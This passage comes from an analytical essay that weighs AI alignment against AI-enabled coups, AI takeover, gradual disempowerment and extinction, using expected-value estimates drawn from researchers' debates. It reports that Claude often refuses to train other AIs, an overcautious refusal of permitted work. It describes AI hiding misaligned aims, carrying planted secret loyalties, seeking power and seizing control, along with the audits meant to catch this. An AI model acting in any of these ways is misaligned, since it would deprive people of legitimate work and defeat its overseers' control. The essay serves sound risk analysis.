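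Davidson also worried that incompetent humans might mishandle threats from other powers or a technology capable of destroying civilisation. An AI able to take over the world would presumably be clever enough to avoid such mistakes. He considered this very important but acknowledged that a human who followed AI advice would do equally well. A ruler too proud to take advice, as many narcissists are, would do worse.

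### Obedient AI and human takeover

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma for developers. Misaligned AI might seize power itself, while AI aligned to its users would give an aspiring dictator the obedient tool he needs.

In the break-even example from the start, strategy B cut the risk of AI takeover from 40% to 30% but doubled the chance of a human takeover in the remaining cases, so 14 worlds in a hundred would end up under a human ruler instead of 6. If an AI takeover is worth 0.1, strategy B stops being worthwhile only when a human takeover is worth less than about −0.055, well below the 0.12 assumed there. For Davidson's conclusion to count against alignment here, human rule would therefore have to be worse than extinction as well as worse than AI rule.

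Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is unavoidable. Some ways of aligning AI could in principle avoid making misuse easier, though they argue that many current techniques, and likely improvements to them, plausibly do make it easier. They recommend making AI harder to manipulate, developing ways to control AI that work even if it is misaligned, and above all improving governance.

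Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of AI-enabled coups disagreed about how far this training should go. The more an AI has to resist powerful people who want to misuse it, the more it needs values of its own, and if those values are wrong, it may resist correction too. One participant feared that an AI with fixed values would have to take over to enforce them. A narrow rule against helping with coups is less dangerous than a complete moral code, but it has to cover situations its writers didn't foresee.

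### Preventing AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Machines that obey one leader could replace soldiers, as Aschenbrenner feared, as well as officials and engineers. Someone could also build AI with a secret loyalty. For example, a chief executive who had already replaced his staff with AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's robots. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that could design weapons, hack military systems or plan a campaign to dismantle constitutional limits.

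Plotters don't strictly need an aligned AI to stage a coup. They could use a misaligned AI that was hiding its aims, and they might hold power for a while before it removed them.

To prevent AI from being openly loyal to a leader, Forethought recommends rules that require it to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Independent teams would test whether models follow the rules. This is difficult because parts of a coup look legal. Lobbying is normal, and searching for a security flaw looks the same whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Companies should therefore record how people use their AI and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions.

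Auditors would look for secret loyalties by examining a model's inner workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Different human teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Developers would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could detect later tampering. These protections have to work against a company's most senior executives, who are best able to get around them.

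The remedy for exclusive access to AI is to share access, though how widely depends on the danger. Forethought would give hacking abilities first to those who protect critical systems. It would usually make AI that is good at strategy widely available, and where that is too risky, it would still give access to all political parties. Several government bodies would oversee AI that can develop weapons, and companies would tell outsiders what their most capable systems can do, including systems they use only internally.

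A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards on the way to power. Forethought hopes that some, such as contract terms built into the software, will be impossible for one side to remove, and that leaders will support protections because any of them could be the victim of someone else's coup. The safeguards also need to be in place before AI can help plotters much. In an interview, Hadshar said that today's checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds and might not cope with vast numbers of fast AI workers.

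Davidson argued that coups deserved more attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people worked on the problem. A critic objected that on this assumption a coup might be good news. If an AI takeover destroys all of the future's value and a human takeover destroys 10%, a coup that ends the race preserves 90%. With no coup and a 30% risk of AI takeover, the expected value is 70%.

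The objection depends on a coup preventing an AI takeover that would otherwise happen. One reply was that plotters have to trust their AI completely, because most people oppose them and can't be asked to supervise it. A misaligned AI could keep the power for itself. If it hands power to the plotters, it was probably aligned, and the country might well have avoided both kinds of takeover without the coup. The critic's side answered that a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as one was useful, so a successful coup would be weak evidence that the AI was aligned.

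Many of the proposed safeguards reduce both risks, so the case for them doesn't depend on which is worse. An audit for loyalty to a chief executive can also find aims that the AI developed by itself, and tight security protects against both human and AI saboteurs. Merging AI development into a single national project is harder to judge. It could reduce racing and make models harder to steal, but it would leave no rival developer able to check the project's work, and the army would depend on one supplier. Forethought advises governments against such a project unless they need it to reduce other risks. If they go ahead, it wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

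## How much better an aligned future is than one run by misaligned AI

Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (v − t), where v is the value of a future without a takeover and t is the value of a future with one. This gain doesn't depend on the starting risk, although the break-even rule, which compares the gain with losses elsewhere, does. One can argue that the gain is smaller than most people assume because t is fairly high, since misaligned AI might do something worthwhile with the universe, or because v is fairly low, since people with obedient AI might waste most of what they have.

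### Unaligned AI as a successor

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs humanity should be happy to see running the universe on their own terms. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0, a good successor is worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. An AI could fall well short of this standard and still make a takeover much less bad than extinction.

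Christiano separated two questions that people easily confuse. The first is whether an AI has experiences that matter, which would make it wrong to mistreat it. The second is whether the universe would be good if the AI got what it wanted. The answers can differ, since a conscious AI could deserve kindness and still want to fill the universe with something worthless. He thought the second question mattered far more for the long run, because a powerful AI's preferences would decide what happens to everything within its reach.

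Many people feel they should be glad for AI descendants to flourish, much as parents are glad for their children. Christiano thought it was just as accurate to compare AIs to companies. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space while maximising some strange equivalent of profit. He also worried that developers would soon be able to make AIs that excel at winning sympathy, and that people who doubted such an AI should inherit the universe might then look like moral monsters.

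Christiano still disagreed with colleagues who thought no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He offered a counterexample that he admitted was wildly impractical, in which we simulate evolution on a computer until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then give that civilisation control of our world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and gain another, which seems better than all of them accepting a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would undermine this exchange by taking a world without giving one up, so the builders would first test whether the simulated civilisation would make the same offer to others. Christiano added that people considering the plan can't be sure they aren't in the simulation themselves, in which case being generous might get them out.

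One critic of the plan pointed out that a civilisation can fully simulate only something smaller than itself. The builders would have to predict how the aliens would behave when running their own simulations, which might be as hard as alignment. Another critic asked whether a successor that people trusted this much would really be unaligned. It would be unaligned in the narrow sense used here, but people would trust it because they expected its values to resemble theirs. The example therefore gives little reassurance about an AI whose values came out wrong by accident.

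Christiano guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align them. He said more thought could move this to 0% or above 90%. He would much prefer aligned AI even if someone knew how to build a successor that would probably be good, because people who keep control can take their time and hand over the universe later if they choose.

### Consciousness and what AIs would do with it

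In 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the case for alignment depends heavily on one's moral view. He began with total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing or satisfied preferences. On this view, if misaligned AIs are conscious and get what they want, their satisfaction counts as much as ours would, so alignment might make little difference.

Barnett doubted that alignment would make future minds more likely to be conscious, though on this view it would matter a great deal if it did. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness arises fairly easily. Leading theories also explain consciousness through kinds of information processing that computers could carry out. Even an AI with a silly goal might enjoy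 achieving it. Barnett compared a paperclip maximiser to a person who longs for a luxury watch, since nobody thinks the watch itself has much moral value either.

Barnett also considered whether aligned AIs would be more likely to create happy beings. Few humans are total utilitarians, and people are having fewer children in much of the world. The conscious beings that humans create in the largest numbers are animals raised for meat. Misaligned AIs will probably have learned human moral concepts from training on human writing. He thought some of them might care more about creating good lives than people do. He concluded that, for a total utilitarian, alignment work is plausibly close to neutral.

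The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. A computer running experiences designed to be as good as possible might produce vastly more wellbeing than one running an ordinary AI worker. If people devote 1% of their resources to such experiences, and each unit does a thousand times as much good as a unit spent on ordinary activity, that 1% produces about ten times as much value as the other 99%. In this example, the comparison between an aligned and a misaligned future depends on whether anyone in charge will deliberately try to create good lives, and hardly at all on what most humans want or whether AI workers are conscious.

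Greenblatt expected that thoughtful humans, after reflection, would agree with him more than AIs would. Barnett replied that an AI that selfishly makes itself extremely happy adds as much wellbeing as one that does the same for somebody else. Greenblatt thought selfish beings would have little reason to create many other beings, and that current training would probably give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences.

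Another participant in the discussion, Rohin, offered a toy model of why human control should be better by human values. The model has a million value systems that all use human moral concepts. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including Rohin's, and weights them equally, so his gets a thousandth of the total. If a misaligned AI's values are drawn at random from the million, his expected share is only a millionth. Human control is therefore a thousand times better for him in this model, even though the AI fully understands human morality.

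The result depends on the draw being random. If half of the AI's values came from the thousand that humans hold, his values would get an expected share of one part in two thousand, and human control would be only twice as good. Barnett's point about training data is a reason to expect some overlap. Nobody has measured how much overlap there would be in an AI that had seized power, and the amount could raise t from almost nothing to half of v.

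The second moral view Barnett considers values the survival of the human species for its own sake. Alignment is clearly good on this view, and so is delay. Someone who holds it could accept a century without a cure for ageing, and billions of extra deaths, to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejected the view because it favours one species over another.

On the third view, only people alive now or in the near future count. Alignment is still valuable, but long delays are harmful, as in Bostrom's calculation. Barnett cited a model by the economist Chad Jones. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable under the model in exchange for very rapid growth. If extra income soon stops adding much, the acceptable risk is far lower, unless AI also greatly extends people's lives. Barnett thought that,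 on this view, significant delays would probably do more harm than good if the risk of extinction was below one in three.

### Putting a number on takeover

In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10% to 30% of the value of human control, and that evolved aliens would achieve 50% to 90%. Like Soares, he expected aliens to be closer to humans in the ways that matter, partly because he would want aliens in our position to show the same consideration to us.

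Greenblatt described an extreme case of how an AI might get its values. A future model reads low-quality text for the equivalent of 100 million years, at one second per word or part of a word. Its developers then train it hard on results, which rewards it for fooling its supervisors. He said this was somewhat worse than he expected in a typical case. Like Davidson, he counted the takeover itself as evidence against the AI's values.

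The person arguing with him, whose position was much like Barnett's, found it bizarre to trust aliens more than machines that had learned from human data. Humans also lie about what they would do with power, and evolution rewards deception too. He ranked four outcomes as percentages of the best one:

| | Built at once | Built in a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned AI | 100 | 50 |
| Unaligned AI | 15 | 25 |

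He hadn't thought much about the exact figures. He halved the value of aligned AI if it came a century later because he cared about the people, relationships and values that exist today, and much of that would be gone. The ranking makes long delays very hard to justify. Even if waiting a century removed all risk of takeover, it would be worthwhile only if building AI at once carried a takeover risk above about 59%.

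But the two agreed on how bad an immediate takeover would be. His 15% is within Greenblatt's range, and Greenblatt said that perhaps only minor quantitative disagreements remained. This agreement is weak evidence, since neither had done much research. Greenblatt had spent about one day on the question and thought that people whose judgement he trusted had spent less than three years on it in total.

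The table below sets the value of an aligned future at 1 and compares these estimates.

| Estimate | Value of a takeover | Gain from cutting the risk by one point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | about 0 | 0.010 |
| Greenblatt, low end | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| The four-outcome ranking | 0.15 | 0.0085 |
| Christiano's guess | 0.25 | 0.0075 |
| Greenblatt, high end | 0.3 | 0.007 |
| Christiano, if more thought raised his guess | 0.9 | 0.001 |
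| Barnett, on total utilitarianism | about 1 | about 0 |

Most of these estimates differ less than the arguments behind them. Going from Soares's figure to the top of Greenblatt's range lowers the gain from an aligned future by less than a third. In the discussion of Christiano's question, someone said that being turned into paperclips wasn't so bad, since it would leave a mark on the universe. Christiano answered that even if a paperclip universe was halfway between extinction and flourishing, avoiding it would still be nearly as important.

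The same estimates matter much more if the alternative to takeover is also poor. If preventing a takeover leads to a future worth only 0.4, perhaps under a dictator, raising t from 0 to 0.3 lowers the gain from 0.004 to 0.001, a drop of three-quarters. The dispute about what AIs would value therefore matters mostly to people who expect bad government after alignment.

Every estimate in the table is 0 or higher, but the value of a takeover could be negative. One participant in the same discussion, who gives special weight to suffering, feared that a superintelligence would create vast numbers of worker programs that can feel pain. Pain is common among animals because it controls behaviour using few resources, and a superintelligence with no rivals might have no reason to develop empathy. But a mind that can foresee the effects of its actions may not need pain to guide it, although fear or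 stress might still be useful. A 2% chance of a future worth −10 would lower t by about 0.2, which in Soares's case would raise the gain from 0.010 to 0.012.

### Who would survive

In 2025, Greenblatt roughly estimated that if misaligned AI took over, about half of everyone alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He counted as deaths some cases where a mind keeps running, such as rewiring someone's brain until they became a very different person, or copying them into a computer when they wouldn't accept this even on reflection.

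The largest danger in Greenblatt's estimate was industrial expansion. AIs that covered the planet in factories and power plants might boil the oceans, and anyone still outside a shelter would die as a side effect. But building shelters and moving people into them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. Greenblatt estimated that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a very slight wish to keep humans alive might be enough for them to do it.

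He thought the AIs were about 85% likely to have such a wish. They might care a little about humans, or expect a reward from someone else who did, such as aliens they met later. He also considered bargains with distant civilisations that the AIs could reason about but never contact. He gave about a 20% chance that a slight wish wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the AIs have the wish and it is enough. After allowing for stronger wishes, and for AIs with no interest in rapid growth, he put the chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity at 25%, and that it would kill everyone at 15%.

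If expansion didn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He gave a further 4% chance of extinction because the AIs had a goal that required killing people or changing them beyond recognition. Commenters thought he was too optimistic about the takeover. One pointed out that an AI with enough working robots could start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill few people and that a nuclear war would probably kill well under half of humanity.

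Another commenter objected to the inference that an AI that cares slightly about humans would use a small share of its resources to save them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents doesn't buy apples 1% of the time, because peaches are always the better purchase. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a galaxy, and an AI would save humans only if it preferred them to whatever else it could do with that galaxy. Greenblatt said he meant a different kind of caring, which is respecting the wishes of beings who already exist. For example, most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But the fact that humans evolved this attitude is a weak reason to expect it in AIs. After the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill most people from 25% to about 35%.

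Soares replied that any weak preference about humans would probably be distorted. An AI that liked having something like people around would be unlikely to prefer existing people to every other version. He was also sceptical that the AIs would save humans to trade them, and thought most ways of doing so involved a step that people would call death. But he emphasised that he and Greenblatt agreed on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and, at best, leave humans as something like zoo animals.

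Whether humans survive a takeover makes little difference to its value because they would keep so few of the available resources. Greenblatt thought the AIs could give humanity an entire star and lose almost nothing, since our galaxy alone has around a hundred billion. If all future beings count, the value of a takeover depends almost entirely on what the AIs do with the other stars. Greenblatt therefore didn't think his estimates should change anyone's plans much. Humans would have lost control of the future whether 25% or 90% of them died.

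For someone who cares only about people alive today, how bad a takeover would be depends heavily on how many people it kills. Suppose that survivors live as long and as well as they would have with aligned AI, and set the value of the aligned future at 1. If half of everyone survives, the takeover is worth 0.5, and each percentage point of takeover risk lowers expected value by 0.005. If only a tenth survive, each point lowers it by 0.009. These figures probably understate the loss, since the survivors would depend on the continued goodwill of systems they couldn't influence.

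### Whose wishes an aligned AI follows

The value of v is uncertain partly because people disagree about whom an aligned AI should obey. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with Greenblatt and said he wanted AI to work like a lawyer, who defends a client's interests without first deciding whether the client deserves it. If people eventually depend on AI to manage their money, follow the news and decide how to vote, an AI with other priorities could leave them with very little say. Patel objected that Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how its model Claude should behave, allows the good of society to override the user's wishes.

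Greenblatt mostly agreed. He noted that the constitution relies on words such as "good" and "virtue" without defining them, so their practical meaning may come from training data that nobody outside the company has seen. An AI with long-term goals of its own might also decide that it could do more good with more power, even though the constitution forbids it to take over. Failures are also harder to recognise in an AI that is meant to act on its own values. For example, Claude often refuses to train another AI to have different properties. This would be an obvious fault if Claude were meant simply to represent its users, but it could be what the developer intended.

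Yet he also saw a danger in AIs that do whatever their users ask, since a government staffed by them would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. Some people, particularly at Anthropic, think it is easier to train an AI to be good than to train it to be a loyal representative. Greenblatt was sceptical and didn't think anyone had tested this.

With loyal AIs, v depends on what people want and on how power is divided among them. Barnett expected most resources to go toward consumption by people alive when developers solve alignment. With AIs that pursue the good, v depends on whether the developer's idea of goodness was right and whether the AIs learned it. If the AIs learned the wrong idea and nobody could correct them, the result might be hard to distinguish from a mild takeover.

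Obedient AIs might also suffer. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if developers create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and endangering humanity. An aligned civilisation could contain far more AI workers than people, and an AI that cares only about humans would have no reason to protect those workers. If an aligned future has a 90% chance of being worth 0.8 and a 10% chance of containing enough misery to be worth −2, its expected value is 0.52. If a takeover is worth 0.1, the gain from cutting takeover risk by one percentage point then falls from 0.007 to 0.0042.

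### How much of the possible value survival secures

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, by William MacAskill, argues that avoiding catastrophe may secure only a small part of the value that is possible. MacAskill thinks humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, meaning that it avoids a near-total loss of value. But he expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than 10% as good as the best one it could feasibly reach.

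If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and surviving futures achieve on average 10% of the best feasible value, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of that value. Leaving the risk alone but making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Nobody can fully achieve either improvement, so smaller steps give a fairer comparison. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 0.1%, while raising one in a hundred surviving futures from average to the best feasible adds 0.72%.

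The 10% figure may seem pessimistic for a world with superintelligent help. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target, partly because the value of a future may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, including how well beings live, how many exist, and how humans treat digital minds. A civilisation that scores 60% on each achieves only about 8% of the possible value, because the shortfalls compound. If the factors are added instead, it achieves 60%. And if there is a fairly low limit to how good a future can be, a pleasant, ordinary utopia may already come close to it.

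A future could be wonderful for everyone in it and still score a very low percentage. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter defending the essays points out that our own world, even without any of its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

On the scale used here, a good jointly governed future is worth 1. If the best feasible future is ten times as good, it would be worth 10, so there may be far more to gain from improving human-led futures than the values used so far imply.

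The value of a takeover is also harder to estimate if almost all the value lies in a few near-best futures. If humans have a 10% chance of reaching one and misaligned AIs have a 1% chance, a takeover is worth about a tenth as much as human control. If the AIs' chance is 5%, it is worth about half as much. Whether the AIs would be pleasant to live alongside, or whether most humans would govern decently, matters much less than whether anyone would aim for a near-best future and reach it.

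According to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill considers the strongest objection to this argument to be that nobody knows how easily people can improve the quality of the future. Alignment researchers can run experiments and measure failures, but people trying to improve civilisation's values over millions of years can do neither. With the figures above, alignment is still the better choice if a year's work on it cuts takeover risk by ten times as much as a year's work on flourishing raises the chance of a near-best future.

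Forethought has also considered deliberately handing the future to AIs that pursue the good. If the default future is as poor as MacAskill believes, such AIs would not have to do very well to improve on it. Humans could keep the nearby part of space for the values they hold today and let the AIs make the distant parts as valuable as possible. This is close to Christiano's idea of a good successor, except that people would make the choice after developing aligned AI and would have time to vet the AIs they were trusting.

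### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if no AI seizes power, humans could end up with little control over the future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people to function. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A state that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does nearly all the work, a state can fund itself by taxing AI profits, and that reason disappears.

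People could lose control of society to AI even if no AI plots against them. Companies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that insist on human oversight, and use their profits to lobby for laws that favour more automation. AI also increasingly shapes what people read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise against the change. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, because every company could get what it asked for while society moved away from what people want.

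In the milder version, people remain rich but lose their influence. They live on investments or government payments while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid humans for land, energy and materials until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result.

The loyal AI representative that Patel wants is a possible defence. If everyone had a superhuman adviser working for them, people might notice what was happening and vote or invest to stop it. This would help most while their votes and property still gave them influence. It would help less if the main problem was competition, since a country that followed such advice and slowed its automation could fall behind one that didn't.

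These outcomes don't count as an AI takeover because nobody seizes control, so they lower v. Suppose a future in which humans keep their influence is worth 0.8, and one in which they gradually lose it is worth 0.1, the same as a takeover. If the second happens in 30% of the worlds that avoid a takeover, v is 0.59, and cutting takeover risk by one percentage point gains 0.0049 instead of 0.007. With a 40% risk of takeover, lowering the chance of gradual disempowerment in the remaining worlds by one point gains 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.0042, which is nearly as much.

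## Whether the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligence is worse than takeover

Some strategies that make an AI takeover less likely also make it more likely that no intelligence from Earth survives. Choosing between these risks requires knowing roughly how likely extinction is, and whether it would be worse for Earth's civilisation to vanish or for misaligned AI to inherit it. Which is worse depends on who, if anyone, would later use the part of space that Earth's civilisation could have settled, though most people would probably guess that vanishing is worse.

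### Extinction risks during a delay

A long halt in AI development would leave people exposed for longer to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, without any help aligned superintelligence might give in preventing them. It would also postpone the point at which AI could sustain itself without humans if a virus killed everyone. Sabotage between states also delays AI, and could escalate into nuclear war.

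Several researchers estimated the risk of total extinction in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fin Moorhouse put it at much less than 1% this century, partly because he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI running. MacAskill preferred to ask whether Earth would pass a point of no return this century. In his scenario, a disaster kills humans and most other mammals, no technological species ever evolves again, and all life on Earth dies out within about a billion years. He guessed this had a 1% to 5% chance.

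These figures combine pandemics, war and every other cause. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thought an engineered pandemic might be the main danger, since natural disasters of that size are so rare. Another participant thought a pandemic was very unlikely to kill everyone unless AI was involved.

If MacAskill's range is spread evenly over the century, a thirty-year halt would carry an extinction risk of 0.3% to 1.5%. If a future without takeover or extinction is worth 0.7, takeover 0.1 and extinction 0, the halt would have to lower takeover risk by 0.35 to 1.75 percentage points to make up for that added risk. This probably overstates the reduction needed, because it assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have removed every other danger at once. On the other hand, pandemics may become easier to engineer over time. A halt that cut takeover risk by ten percentage points would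 still be well worth the added extinction risk.

### Whether another species would take over from humans

If a disaster kills every human, another intelligent species might still evolve. Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a 2023 comment by MacAskill that one could reasonably put the chance of this at 90%. Riché points out elsewhere that Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years. If life tends to become more intelligent over time, human extinction might only delay the arrival of a civilisation that can settle space.

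Mogensen was much less hopeful. Humans depend on a culture in which each generation adds to the techniques it inherits, and, citing Powell's *Contingency and Convergence*, he found it plausible that evolution seldom produces such a culture. A pandemic might leave most other animals unharmed, but that wouldn't help much if none of their descendants developed technology. Our having developed it is weak evidence that another species would, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where some species did.

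Estimates of the risk of total extinction depend on how likely another intelligent species would be to replace humans. If that chance were 90%, a 1% risk of total extinction would require a 10% risk of human extinction from causes that left no AI behind, and a 5% risk would require a 50% risk. Someone who expects a replacement should therefore usually give a much lower estimate of total extinction than someone who agrees with Mogensen.

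A successor species might also use its power badly. Brian Tomasik, whose writing Riché quotes, thought that bonobos might be kinder than humans and that chimpanzees or killer whales might be much crueller. He expected a random successor to be less compassionate on balance, because humans seem unusually compassionate for animals. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to settle space must have learned to cooperate. Tomasik replied that it might have cooperated through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that didn't extend to outsiders.

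### If space would otherwise stay empty

So far, extinction has been worth 0, which makes sense if nobody else would ever use the resources Earth's civilisation left behind. Since somebody might, 0 must now mean that this region of space stays empty. The values of human-led and AI-led futures don't change, but extinction can be worth more or less than 0.

There is a decent case that the part of the universe humans could affect would stay empty if all Earth-originating intelligence died out. Estimates of the number of alien civilisations usually multiply several factors, such as how many planets could support life and how often life begins on them. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this method misleads when people enter a single best guess for each factor, because the true value could be many orders of magnitude higher or lower. Once the calculation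 includes that uncertainty, it gives a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. Toby Ord later told MacAskill he thought it more likely than not that no one else exists in the part of the universe that humans could affect.

If he is right, a takeover is better than extinction whenever t, the value of a takeover, is above 0. Most of the estimates compared earlier were at least slightly above 0. A universe in which AIs achieved only 10% of the possible value would still be better than an empty one, which would have no value.

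The comparison also depends on whether the AI would be conscious. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, expected a misaligned AI to have no experiences and thought its survival shouldn't count as the survival of life. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the debate, also wanted to count a world of unconscious AI as extinction. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance of many conscious AIs after a takeover. If Colbourn is right and nothing else about the AI's future has value, t is 0, so takeover and extinction are equally bad in an otherwise empty region. If someone else would have used the space, takeover could be worse, because even an unconscious AI could keep them out.

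### Finnveden's estimate of who else would arrive

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019), Lukas Finnveden tried to estimate how much of the region alien civilisations would use. He started from the observation that no aliens seem to have reached our galaxy. By his count, there are about 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets from which a civilisation could have arrived by now. If one planet in 10^15 produced a civilisation that spread between galaxies, about 17 such civilisations should have reached us already, so they must be rarer than that.

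Finnveden's next step brings his estimate of how common civilisations are back up. Under the self-indication assumption, people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If civilisations like ours are ten billion times as common under one hypothesis as under another, the first gets ten billion times as much extra weight. This favours hypotheses on which civilisations are as common as they can be without making it too surprising that none has reached us. His median estimate was about one civilisation per 26 million billion Earth-like planets.

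He then simulated civilisations appearing across the universe and spreading at 80% of the speed of light, each keeping whatever it reached first. On average, Earth's civilisation could claim only 5% of the space within its reach, because others would already have the rest. If it never claimed that 5%, others would eventually reach 64% of it, and 36% would stay empty. Finnveden's summary gives these shares as about 70% and 30%. When he changed assumptions such as how quickly planets formed, the share that others would reach varied from roughly 50% to 80%. Humans and misaligned AI would have the same region to settle, so its small size doesn't affect the comparison between them.

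If a future run by others is worth a, extinction is worth about 0.7a, so a takeover worth t is better than extinction only if t is above 0.7a. If a is 0.5, extinction is worth 0.35. A takeover worth 0.1 would then be considerably worse than extinction, because the AIs would occupy space that others would have used better.

The table shows how much a takeover has to be worth before it is better than extinction.

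| Share of the region that others would use | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 84% | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The middle column is a moderate choice. Greenblatt guessed that evolved aliens would achieve 0.5 to 0.9 of the value of human control, and Soares's figures imply that about three in eight of the alien powers that might overtake humanity would be misaligned AIs. If evolved aliens are worth 0.7 and alien-built AI is worth 0.1, the average is about 0.48. Greenblatt's range for a takeover by AI from Earth was 0.1 to 0.3, so on these numbers extinction is less bad than takeover.

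This changes how much extinction risk is acceptable. In the earlier deterrence example, where a future without takeover is worth 0.7 and a takeover is worth 0.1, cutting takeover risk by five percentage points justified up to 4.3 points of extra extinction risk. If extinction is worth 0.35, the same cut justifies up to about 8.6 points. Similarly, according to a reply in the LessWrong discussion *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth …*, nuclear extinction would be much less bad than a takeover if aliens would use the resources as well as humans would. With a = 1 and t = 0, extinction loses 0.3 and takeover loses 1, more than three times as much.

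### How much depends on anthropic assumptions

Many philosophers reject the self-indication assumption. Under a rival view, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. In a large enough universe, somebody like us would exist however rare civilisations are, so our existence would be no evidence that they are common. Someone who reasons this way can still accept Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion and expect the region to stay mostly empty.

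Finnveden prefers anthropic decision theory, under which he should act as if aliens are common, whether or not he believes they are. If civilisations like ours are common, many exact copies of us face the same choice and will decide as we do, so our decision affects far more places than it would if civilisations were rare. For someone who adds up the value in all those places, the 70% is a weight for making decisions, not a forecast of what will happen near Earth.

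Riché built on this approach in *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025). He took his main estimate from Tristan Cook's 2022 model of fast-expanding civilisations, published in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He measured areas on one of Cook's graphs and estimated that other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources if Earth's civilisation never expanded. His conservative alternative, taken from Finnveden, was 64%.

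These figures apply if one's choices count as evidence about what exact copies elsewhere will do. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, Riché found that the share was probably below 50% using Cook's model and below 1% using Finnveden's. He argued that someone unsure which theory is right should still act mostly on the first set of figures, because there may be so many copies that the stakes are much higher if they count. This won't persuade people who distrust arguments in which huge stakes outweigh ordinary doubts.

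A simpler compromise is to average the two possibilities. If an empty region and Finnveden's estimate get equal weight and a = 0.5, the value of extinction is about 0.18. That is within Greenblatt's range for a takeover, so it isn't clear which outcome is worse.

Riché named two practical reasons why 84% could be wrong. It leaves out the chance that another species from Earth would settle space after humans died out, which would raise the total that someone recovers. But aliens might not arrive for tens of billions of years, by which time many stars would have burned out. He guessed that this loss would lower the figure to about 79%. (If most usable energy comes from dark matter or dark energy, he expected much less to disappear.)

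### Objections about the value of other civilisations

Riché's case for worrying less about extinction also requires aliens to use resources about as well as humans would. He starts from the idea that humanity is typical of the civilisations that could settle space, and that nobody knows enough about the others to say whether humanity would do better or worse.

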